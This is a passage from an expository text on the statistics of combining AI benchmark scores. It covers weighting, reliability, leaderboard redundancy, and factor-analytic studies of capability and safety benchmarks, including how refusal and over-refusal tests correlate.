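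Psychologists usually welcome a high ωₕ. *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* treats values above 0.50 as acceptable and values above 0.75 as preferable. R Documentation's *omega {psych}*, the manual page for a widely used program, quotes researchers who regard ωₕ as evidence of validity as well as reliability. That makes sense if the general factor is what the test is meant to measure. But in the earlier example of twenty benchmarks, where ωₕ is 0.79, a higher ωₕ means that the "safety" score tracks capability more closely.

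### Random error

A system's score can change from one run to the next because its replies vary, because the judge is inconsistent, or because a short test happens to include items that suit it. Such error weakens the composite's correlation with any outcome whose own error is unrelated. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = error-free correlation × √reliability

If the errors on different tests are unrelated, the composite's reliability is

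1 − Σwᵢ²Var(eᵢ) / Var(S)

where eᵢ is the random error in test i. Averaging usually helps because independent errors partly offset one another. It helps much less when the tests themselves cancel. Suppose two standardised tests each have a reliability of 0.9. If they correlate at 0.7, their average has a reliability of 0.94. If they correlate at −0.7, most of the real differences between systems cancel but the errors don't, and the reliability falls to 0.67. Where an error-free composite would correlate at 0.5 with safe behaviour after release, the observed correlation would be 0.49 in the first case and 0.41 in the second.

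Random error in a single predictor only makes its relationship with the outcome look weaker, but with several predictors it can create an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose safe behaviour depends only on truthfulness, with an effect of 0.5, and truthfulness correlates at 0.6 with refusal. An analyst enters both in a regression but measures truthfulness with a reliability of 0.7. Because the noisy score captures only part of truthfulness, the regression attributes some of the remaining effect to refusal, which appears to have an effect of 0.12.

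Millimet and Paloyo (2026) prove in *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* that when a composite stands in for a latent variable in a regression with other predictors, no linear weighting can guarantee that all the estimates approach their true values as the sample grows. Researchers who use a regression to relate a safety composite to incidents therefore need to justify their choice of index, because their result depends partly on it.

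### Stated and actual importance in published indices

Makers of economic and social indices have faced the same problem for decades. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who averages staff scores for publications, teaching and administration, intending them to count equally. The scores are standardised, and only teaching and administration are correlated, at 0.7. The squared correlation with the total is then 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that the dean values teaching almost three times as much as publications.

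Paruolo and colleagues prefer the squared correlation to the effective weight because an effective weight can be negative, which makes no sense for a part of a variance. Their full measure, which also allows for curved relationships, estimates how much the composite's variance would fall, on average, if one part were held constant. But squaring hides the direction of a relationship. In the five-test example, the squared correlation is 0.22 for harmless requests and 0.18 for truthfulness, so the harmless-request test looks slightly more important even though it is related to the total in the wrong direction. The two measures are best reported together.

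They applied their measure to six published indices. For each part of an index, they compared its stated and actual importance, both relative to a part with the largest weight. The last column of the table gives the largest difference they found, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Index | What the makers stated | What the data showed | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Three equal parts | Nearly equal importance | 0.07 |
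| Index of African Governance | Five equal parts | The rule of law mattered more than the other four | 0.34 |
| Academic Ranking of World Universities, 2008 | Weights of 10% or 20% | Shares of importance between 14% and 19% | 0.36 |
| *Times Higher Education* ranking, 2008 | 20% for the teacher–student ratio | A 9% share of importance | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 11% for school enrolment, 33% for income | Nearly equal importance | 0.63 |
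| Sustainable Society Index | Equal weights for sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world" | The first accounted for about two-thirds of the variance and the second for less than a tenth | 0.91 |

The two largest gaps come from strong positive correlations in one index and negative correlations in the other. The parts of the 2009 Human Development Index correlate at between 0.70 and 0.81, so they rank countries similarly and the weights are, in the researchers' words, "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some parts are negatively correlated, with one correlation as low as −0.62, so they cancel each other out when averaged.

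An obvious remedy is to calculate the weights from the intended importance of each indicator. If the relationships are linear, exactly one set of weights achieves a given target, but some of those weights may be negative. With a negative weight, a country would lose points by improving. Paruolo and colleagues tried this remedy on every index except the 2010 Human Development Index, which was already balanced and wasn't a weighted sum. Only the Sustainable Society Index, the worst matched of the six, could reach its targets with positive weights.

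Beauducel and Kock give a formula for the weights when tests are standardised. If R is the table of correlations between the tests and t lists the relative sizes of their intended correlations with the composite, the weights are proportional to R⁻¹t. For the five-test example with equal targets, each refusal test gets 16 per cent of the weight, harmless requests 43 per cent and truthfulness 10 per cent. The composite then correlates equally with all five tests, but only weakly, at 0.32.

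These weights also depend on the panel, so adding new systems could change an old system's score even if nobody retested it. Paruolo and colleagues suggest other responses, including not combining conflicting parts or using a rule that doesn't let strength on one part make up for weakness on another.

The choice of averaging formula can also give a few tasks most of the weight. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of how much AI systems speed up existing software, combines 498 tasks with a harmonic mean, in which low values count most. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculated that a system's ten worst tasks carried between 59 and 83 per cent of the weight in its score. One failed task carried a third of the weight for Claude Opus 4.5. Penalising severe failures may be sensible, but the resulting score is a poor guide to performance on the other 488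 tasks.

### Redundancy in AI leaderboards

Sha and Zhao examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked systems by their average on six capability benchmarks. To measure overlap, they use the effective dimension of a suite. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of its principal components, then

effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

For six benchmarks, the effective dimension is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance and 6 if all six components have equal variance. The five-test example, with two clear groups of tests and some variation within them, has an effective dimension of 2.1. The leaderboard's was 1.7 across 4,576 systems and ranged from 1.5 to 2.2 in subgroups. Sha and Zhao recommend the measure as a quick check rather than an exact count of abilities.

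The clearest overlap was between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in 14 subjects. Their rank correlation was 0.96, so the average counted almost the same ranking twice. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether systems follow instructions, changed it by 0.30, the largest effect of any benchmark.

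Removing even the redundant MMLU-Pro changed the leaderboard. The leader fell to fourth place, and 1,477 systems moved by more than 100 places. But 100 places is only about 2 per cent of the list, and nine of the top ten systems stayed in the top ten. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.95, on a scale from −1 (they disagree on the order of every pair of systems) to 1 (they agree on every pair). When the score used only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, τ was 0.84 and five of the top ten remained.

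They also drew 10,000 sets of random weights, with every way of dividing the total equally likely. The leader changed in 38 per cent of the draws, and 23 systems came first at least once. When they drew weights closer to equality, the leader changed in 12 per cent. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, so it would have been a poor choice for a buyer who needed mathematics.

First place is the least stable part of any ranking, because a small change in score can change which system holds it. The random-weight test is therefore better evidence against naming a winner than against using the ranking to separate strong systems from weak ones.

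A high correlation between two benchmarks doesn't prove that they measure the same ability. Sha and Zhao point out that two distinct abilities may rise together in current systems. If so, evaluators who drop one benchmark would save effort now but could fail to notice a future system that has only one of the abilities. This is a good reason to keep running both tests, but not to give each full weight in the average.

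*A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) found similar redundancy in tests of physical AI, meaning systems meant to understand and act in physical space. It compared 51 systems on 12 benchmarks. Two pairs of benchmarks had rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.86. Replacing each pair with its average moved 22 systems by three or more places in the ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places and MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine.

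One of those pairs tests pointing at objects or locations, and its two benchmarks have the widest spreads of the 12, with standard deviations of 18 and 20 points compared with 6 for the narrowest. A plain average of the raw scores therefore gives pointing extra weight, both because it is counted twice and because its scores vary most. The 12 benchmarks also share a general factor. Their first principal component accounts for 55 per cent of their variance and correlates at 0.95 with general vision and language capability, which Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated from nine other benchmarks. They don't present their merged ranking as the correct one, since merging is also a choice.

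### The case for equal weights

Despite these problems, equal weights have advantages. Anyone with the scores can recompute the average and see why a system moved up or down. Makers can set the weights before seeing any results, which leaves less room to favour a particular system. The weights also stay the same when the panel changes, although standardised scores don't.

Weights estimated from data can reflect chance patterns in the particular systems tested. With 30 systems, the typical error in the correlation between two unrelated tests is about 0.19. A formula that uses all the correlations at once may turn such errors into large differences between weights, especially when some tests are nearly duplicates.

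Weights estimated from the data can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the five-test example, the first principal component, which maximises variance, gives truthfulness a weight of zero because truthfulness correlates with none of the other tests. It gives the harmless-requests test a negative weight nearly as large as the positive weight on each refusal test, so a system would raise its score by refusing harmless requests. Paruolo and colleagues note that index makers rarely use principal component weights, which are hard to interpret and don't reflect anyone's priorities.

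The best evidence for equal weights comes from a prediction test. Lin and Lin hid groups of related benchmarks, ranked systems on the rest, and checked how well the ranking matched each hidden benchmark. Giving similar benchmarks less weight, instead of weighting all benchmarks equally, changed the average rank correlation by only −0.002 in one panel and +0.002 in the other, both well within the margin of error. A plain average of standardised scores reached correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 in the two panels, compared with 0.75 and 0.65 for the first principal component.

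That last comparison is a little unfair to principal components, because about 90 per cent of the scores were missing and the analysis filled the gaps with averages. A factor model that used only the observed scores did slightly better than the plain average, at 0.85 against 0.82. Any composite dominated by general capability also has an advantage in predicting other capability benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that equal weights would predict harm well.

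Some evidence favours estimated weights. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which scores the quality of benchmarks rather than AI systems, compared equal weights with a method that gives less weight to uninformative or redundant parts. With random noise added to the scores, the ranking was more stable under the estimated weights at most noise levels. Equal weights are a sensible default when data are scarce, but the score's maker still needs to check for duplicates. The maker can merge near-identical tests by a published rule, then weight the resulting groups equally.

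### When correlation is harmless

Correlation between tests is an advantage if they all measure the one thing a composite is supposed to measure. Suppose the three refusal tests correlate with each other at 0.8 only because they share a refusal factor. Each test then correlates with that factor at 0.89, and their average correlates with it at 0.96. The average therefore measures refusal better than any one test does, and it is biased only if someone labels it "safety". Correlation also preserves the intended balance when standardised tests have equal weights and every pair correlates equally, because their effective weights are then equal.

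Positive correlations make the choice of weights less important. The table compares an equally weighted composite of three standardised tests with one that weights them 3 to 2 to 1.

| Correlation between every pair of tests | Correlation between the two composites |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.93 |
| −0.4 | 0.68 |

Several recent benchmarks report this kind of stability. The ranking in *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI systems with behavioural experiments, was the same under four weightings, including one that left out two of its three levels of scoring. In *StoreBench* (2026), where systems run an online shop, the top four places and the last place were the same under three weightings. *FinTrace* (2026) averages nine measures of performance on financial tasks, and its ranking of 13 systems was unchanged in five of the nine cases when one measure was left out at a time.

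A ranking that passes these checks doesn't depend much on a debatable choice of weights, but it may still measure the wrong thing. A composite dominated by general capability would pass them easily.

Correlation is also harmless if the weights are meant only to set how much a point on one test is worth relative to a point on another. A hospital might decide that one point of truthfulness is worth one point on any refusal test. The unweighted total then reflects its preferences correctly, however the tests correlate. But the hospital couldn't use a high total as good evidence that a system was truthful, since the total and the truthfulness score correlate at only 0.42 in the five-test panel.

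## What latent variable models find in capability benchmarks

A general factor can account for most of the variation in a suite's average score even when its benchmarks correlate only weakly with each other. Anyone who averages AI benchmarks therefore needs to know whether the benchmarks share such a factor and what it consists of. Researchers have looked for one mainly in capability benchmarks, which test skills such as mathematics, coding and reading, because thousands of systems have been tested on the same ones.

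### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 systems on 27 tasks from HELM, Stanford's general suite of language benchmarks. The systems had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The average correlation between task scores was 0.56. An exploratory factor analysis gave three correlated factors that together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. The factors were comprehension (tasks such as summarising news articles), language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning (including mathematics problems and pattern puzzles).

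BBQ and TruthfulQA, which evaluators often count towards safety, loaded on the same reasoning factor as the mathematics tests, both at about 1.0. TruthfulQA checks whether a system repeats common misconceptions. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system does well on both safety tests by working out the answer on the spot instead of relying on stored associations.

The three-factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Such a model has to estimate 105 quantities, which is far too many for 29 systems. Two developers, OpenAI and Cohere, also accounted for 17 of the 29. But a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small panels, sorted the tasks into much the same groups.

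In 2024 the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied a much larger panel. According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 systems from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They then assigned the benchmarks to abilities from a theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no model built on those abilities fitted acceptably. Their final model had a general factor behind every benchmark and one narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Its CFI was 0.984, but its RMSEA of 0.089 exceeded the usual cutoff. The general factor had an average loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Ilić and Gignac concluded that the scores show achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and found little evidence of fluid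 intelligence.

A three-factor model can be consistent with a single general factor. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and those two correlate with each other at 0.22. The formula that turned three benchmark correlations into loadings also works for three factors. It gives comprehension a squared loading of 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22 = 0.997 on a general factor above them, so the two would be almost identical. Comprehension also has the strongest correlation with model size, at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. But the confidence interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53, so the panel is too small to confirm that comprehension is the general factor.

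### Six structures compared

With 88 million answers from 4,287 systems, Hardy and colleagues had enough data to compare rival structures properly. The data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, to which anyone could submit an openly available system until the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The six benchmarks were BBH, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, MATH, MuSR and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

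The benchmarks have more than 20,000 items in total, too many to include in one factor model. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random sample of items from each benchmark, fitted six structures to the sample, and repeated the process 400 times. Five are the structures described earlier, from independent factors to the bifactor model. The sixth is a bifactor model whose narrower factors can correlate with one another.

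The table gives the average results. The second column of figures is from the test with shuffled benchmark labels. The last column is the chance that a model rates a correct held-out answer as likelier to be correct than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Structure | CFI | CFI after shuffling | RMSEA | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.95 |
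| One factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.059 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.054 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.054 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.043 | 0.77 |

The independent-factors model fits very poorly because it predicts no correlation between benchmarks. It still predicts held-out answers as well as any other model, because it gives each system a separate score for each benchmark, and a system's other answers on MATH, for example, predict its next one well. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether the benchmarks share a factor. The fit measures are more informative here, and a single factor alone raises CFI from 0.34 to 0.76.

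Hardy and colleagues chose the bifactor model, which tied for the best held-out accuracy and fitted significantly better than all simpler structures in every sample. The correlated bifactor model fitted better still but predicted held-out answers much worse. They interpreted this as a sign of overfitting and kept the model only to check how far extra flexibility could improve the fit.

Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for the correlated-factors model's poor predictions. The second-order model has only nine fewer parameters and fits equally well, but its held-out accuracy is 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the correlated-factors model. Difficulty in estimating the factor scores seems at least as likely an explanation.

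No structure reaches the customary CFI threshold of 0.95, and the bifactor model's lead should be discounted somewhat because such models tend to fit well even when they are wrong. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this problem in human data and say that nobody has studied whether it also affects AI data. Their shuffling test, which assigns items to benchmarks at random, gives some idea of its size. The bifactor model still has a CFI of 0.80 after shuffling, as good as the second-order model with the correct assignment. Nearly half of its advantage over a single-factor model remains, and that part can't be due to the benchmark labels.

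Shuffling doesn't count against the general factor, which loads on every item whatever its label, but it does suggest that the benchmarks are less distinct than their names imply. The reliability of the factor scores suggests the same. In the bifactor model, the median reliability was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for the MATH factor, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four benchmark factors. With this many items, a system's score on the BBH factor, for example, would be mostly noise once the analyst removed the general factor.

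Items from different benchmarks were generally more closely related than any of the six structures predicted. The clearest exception was IFEval and MuSR, whose items were less closely related than predicted.

### Size, tuning and rankings

Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor in the bifactor model depends on a system's size and training. The table shows the expected change in each factor when the parameter count rises tenfold, and the change associated with instruction tuning, which trains a system to do what users ask. Reliability here is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and its variance across samples of items. A value near 1 means the slope was much the same whichever items they drew.

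| Factor | Change for ten times the size | Reliability of that slope | Change with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 |

Size mainly raises the general factor. Larger systems tend to do better on BBH or GPQA because they are better in general, with little extra gain in whatever is specific to those benchmarks. Only MMLU-Pro has a sizeable direct slope on size, perhaps because larger systems can store more facts.

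Instruction tuning, by contrast, is associated with a large rise in the IFEval factor, as one would hope, and a fall in the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a system to follow instructions may make it worse at loosely structured reasoning. They also report that size has a small negative effect on MuSR, but the slope in their table is slightly positive and has almost no reliability. All of these figures rely on labels that uploaders gave their own systems, so they can't show what tuning would do to any particular system.

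Ranking the systems by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average changes the very top of the ranking more than the ranking overall. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.86 and a Kendall's τ of 0.66, so about one pair of systems in six swaps order. About 90 per cent of the top tenth stays in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 43 systems in the top 1 per cent stays there.

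Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise. This fits Sha and Zhao's finding that a small change in weights could change the leader, but noise may not be the whole explanation. The leaderboard average rewards skills specific to IFEval and MATH, which the general factor leaves out. Hardy and colleagues' estimates of the general factor also account for each system's size, type of training and contributor. This pulls a system's estimate towards the usual result for its kind, so an exceptionally good small system could lose places even if its leaderboard score contained no error.

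### Does the general factor stand in for size?

Kearns argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is an artifact of system size. Larger systems do better on almost everything, so a factor model that leaves out size will produce a latent variable that only reflects size. His remedy is to include size in the model as a cause of the latent capabilities.

He tested this on 4,395 systems from the same leaderboard, using 19 subtasks of BBH such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of objects as people swap them. He fitted four versions of an exploratory model with five factors. Two of them include size. Two of them, one with size and one without, first transform the scores:

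transformed score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)]

Here c is the score a system would get by guessing, and the formula leaves out two constants that only shift and stretch the scale. The transformation accounts for the S-shaped curve that scores usually follow as systems improve. On a task with two options, going from 55 to 60 per cent counts twice as much as going from 75 to 80 per cent.

| Version | Largest factors' shares of the common variance | RMSEA |
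|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw scores, with size | Not reported | 0.089 |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns compares the first version with the last and concludes that including size removes the dominant factor. But the third version contains no information about size, and its factor shares are almost the same as the last version's. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. The second version would test his claim more directly, but he gives no factor shares for it.

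Shares of 41 and 36 per cent do not rule out a general factor either. The shares in an exploratory analysis depend on how the software rotates the factors. Kearns also allows his factors to correlate, so a general factor could lie above them, as it could above the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found. All three of Kearns's larger factors also rise with model size.

A simpler analysis in the same thesis is more informative about model size. The average rank correlation between the 19 subtasks is 0.64. It falls to 0.48 after Kearns fits a curve for size to each subtask and removes what the curve explains. The variance of the largest component falls from 11.7 to 9.3, out of a total of 19. Parameter count therefore explains some, but less than half, of what the subtasks share.

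Including size has some statistical support. With transformed scores, it improves the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743. But chi-square worsens from 1,547 to 2,127, with 14 more degrees of freedom. The extra degrees of freedom come from assuming that size affects the 19 subtasks only through the five factors. An increase of 580 is strong evidence that size also affects some subtasks directly, although with 4,395 systems those direct effects could be small.

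Kearns also tested his model's predictions. He hid one subtask at a time, estimated each system's capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the hidden subtask. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. His model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). That test doesn't account for the two methods being compared on the same subtasks. A paired test on the errors he reports does, and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. A single subtask accounts for 70 per cent of the difference. Even a clear win over principal components wouldn't have shown that including size was the reason.

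### One scale for many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes a single dimension from the start and examines how much it can explain. Its aim is to compare systems that have never taken the same tests. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The paper uses the two-parameter formula from item response theory, treating a system's capability as the latent variable and each whole benchmark as a single item. To fix the scale, it sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, to 0 and its discrimination to 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83 and 93 per cent.

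For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the model explains 81 per cent of the variance on average. The scale also agrees well with the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues didn't use task length to build the scale. Capability explains 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. Capability and task length both rise from year to year, which accounts for some of the agreement.

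Epoch AI, the research group where three of the paper's researchers work, now publishes a version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It shares a weakness with plain averages. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the answers would be the same.

Systems depart from the single scale in a consistent way. Anthropic's Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini systems did better than predicted on GeoBench.

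Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern from a principal component analysis of the same collection. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and all of its main weights are positive. The second is barely larger than expected from random data. It gives positive weights to tests of working independently on a computer and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring systems on it were all Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

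This analysis filled in missing scores by averaging the results of similar systems, which can make the data look more orderly than they are. A borderline component could easily change with a different method. Still, the pattern matches the systematic errors that Ho and colleagues found without filling any gaps. It also fits the fact that Anthropic was known to be working on coding at the time.

Epoch AI's benchmark categories matter much less than the single scale. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. One would therefore expect two mathematics benchmarks, for instance, to correlate only a little more strongly than two benchmarks from different categories.

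### Common ability, effort or choice of panel

Krakauer distinguishes between a general factor as a statistical regularity in the scores and as a single capacity that causes them. All of these studies found the regularity, or at least strong positive correlations that would support it, but they differ on its cause.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work to improve, but developers improve them all because customers want systems that can do many things.

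Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its systems exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. But they might do so even if skills transferred well, because direct practice could still be the quickest way to improve.

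In the contingent world, the general factor would largely measure how much effort went into a system. Parameter count is a crude measure of that effort. Ho and colleagues estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year, so a recent small system can match an older large one. The correlations that remain after Kearns adjusts for size could therefore come from better data, longer training or more skilled developers. His analysis can't separate these from a common ability.

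Even if size or effort causes the general factor, the factor could still be real. Good childhood nutrition makes people taller, for example, but height is still a real trait that affects which shelves they can reach. Kearns treats a strong relationship with size as a reason to doubt the factor, while Hardy and colleagues treat it as a finding about the factor. The relationship is compatible with both views.

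If size acted only through a general factor, its effects on the benchmarks would be proportional to their loadings on that factor, but they aren't quite. Size has an additional effect on the MMLU-Pro factor, and the rise in chi-square in Kearns's model suggests direct effects on some BBH subtasks. Size could still raise a common ability, but it must have other effects too.

The choice of systems can also create or enlarge a general factor. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.2 among systems released in the same year, and each year's progress raises both scores equally. If the variance between years is three times the variance within a year, the correlation across all years is (3 + 0.2) / (3 + 1) = 0.8. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own correlations, since systems released years apart differ on almost any task. Differences in system size can have a similar effect. For example, the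 correlation between MATH and MuSR was negative among well-known systems but positive across the whole leaderboard.

Krakauer tried to track the general factor over time, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among systems released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among those released in the following six months, and 64 per cent among later systems. He links the fall to systems trained to reason at length, which improved more on some tasks than on others.

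The explanation is plausible, but the panels for the three periods contain only eight, seven and four systems. With four systems, four unrelated benchmarks would by chance produce a first component explaining about 60 per cent of the variance on average. The 64 per cent in the last period is therefore no evidence of a general factor, and it is not good evidence that the factor had weakened. Krakauer himself says that the last panel is too small to confirm a second factor.

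The choice of panel probably affects the size of the general factor more than whether one appears. The factor's reported share of the variance ranges from about half to 92 per cent, depending on the systems, the benchmarks and the method. An analyst can't apply a share estimated from a panel that mixes old and new systems, or tiny and huge ones, to a choice between this year's leading systems. But correlations among the BBH subtasks remain substantial after an adjustment for size, so differences in size alone don't account for them.

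Telling whether the general factor reflects a common ability or developers' broad effort would take different evidence. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers haven't trained for and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a given system.

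## What latent variable models find in safety benchmarks

Capability benchmarks almost all correlate positively, so researchers mostly argue about what their general factor means. But some safety benchmarks correlate negatively with each other, even though a higher score is better on each, and studies differ on whether safety benchmarks share a general factor.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

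Fonseca Rivera and colleagues carried out the largest factor analysis of safety benchmarks so far. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave every system eight ability estimates. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis on those estimates and allowed the factors to correlate.

The factor analysis included 134 of the 192 systems. It left out 23 that lacked answers on at least one benchmark and 35 more for which the judges failed to score at least one item. These exclusions may not be random. Judges sometimes fail because they refuse to grade harmful text, so the analysis may have excluded more of the systems that write it.

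A single factor explains 47 per cent of the variance and fits very badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explain 69 per cent, with a CFI of 0.88. Three factors explain 77 per cent, with a CFI of 0.97, which is above the usual threshold. None of the models meets the RMSEA threshold, but RMSEA tends to overstate misfit in models with few degrees of freedom, and the three-factor model has only seven.

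| Benchmark | Stated subject | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusal | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness (negative) |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
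| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusal | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) tests whether systems still refuse harmful requests when their style changes. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

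The factor names are less well supported than the numbers. Do-Not-Answer is a collection of harmful requests, but it helps define the truthfulness factor because it correlates at 0.52 with TruthfulQA. AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56. If each reflected only its own factor, that correlation would be close to zero, so at least one of them must also reflect something else. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they chose the names by eye and that these need more validation.

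The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of parallel analysis keeps three factors, while a version based on principal components keeps two. They also fitted models directly to the items and predicted the answers of systems left out of the fitting. The log-likelihood of those answers improved by 14,718 with a second dimension, 6,794 with a third and 2,286 with a fourth. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily, favoured two dimensions. They therefore treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

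### The reversal problem

OR-Bench-Hard rewards systems for answering harmless requests, and it correlates negatively with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The average correlation among the three is

(0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) / 3 = −0.18

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raises the score, changes the average to

(0.89 + 0.67 + 0.77) / 3 = 0.78

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined how this affects a short test. For each of seven composites, they chose 25 items to suit each system and checked how well the results reproduced the full composite's ranking.

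| Composite | Average correlation among its parts | Rank correlation with the full composite |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and reversed OR-Bench-Hard | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight benchmarks | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
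| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |

A composite is much easier to estimate when its parts agree. With all eight benchmarks and 25 random items, reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. Choosing the items carefully without the reversal raised it only to 0.79.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the reversal as correcting the composite. That is true if the composite is supposed to measure how strictly a system refuses, but the reversal is a mistake if the composite is supposed to measure safety in any sense that includes being useful, because a system could get a perfect score on the reversed version by refusing everything. With standardised scores, the reversed three-part composite correlates at −0.88 with answering harmless requests. The original composite correlates at −0.32, but a system that stops refusing harmless requests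 still gains points on it.

The original composite may also be more coherent than it looks. Systems can differ in how readily they refuse anything suspicious and in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard correlate at −0.7, the difference between their standardised scores accounts for 85 per cent of their combined variance and mostly reflects strictness. Their sum accounts for the other 15 per cent and comes closer to measuring how well systems tell requests apart, which is what many buyers want. A short test measures the sum poorly because systems differ less on it, which makes random error relatively larger. This imprecision is a reason to add items rather than to reward the opposite behaviour.

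The same rule would reward false answers, because AHB and TruthfulQA are also negatively correlated. That would be absurd, even if it made the composite more coherent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that any combined score involves a choice about how to value different outcomes, and the correlations can't determine that choice.

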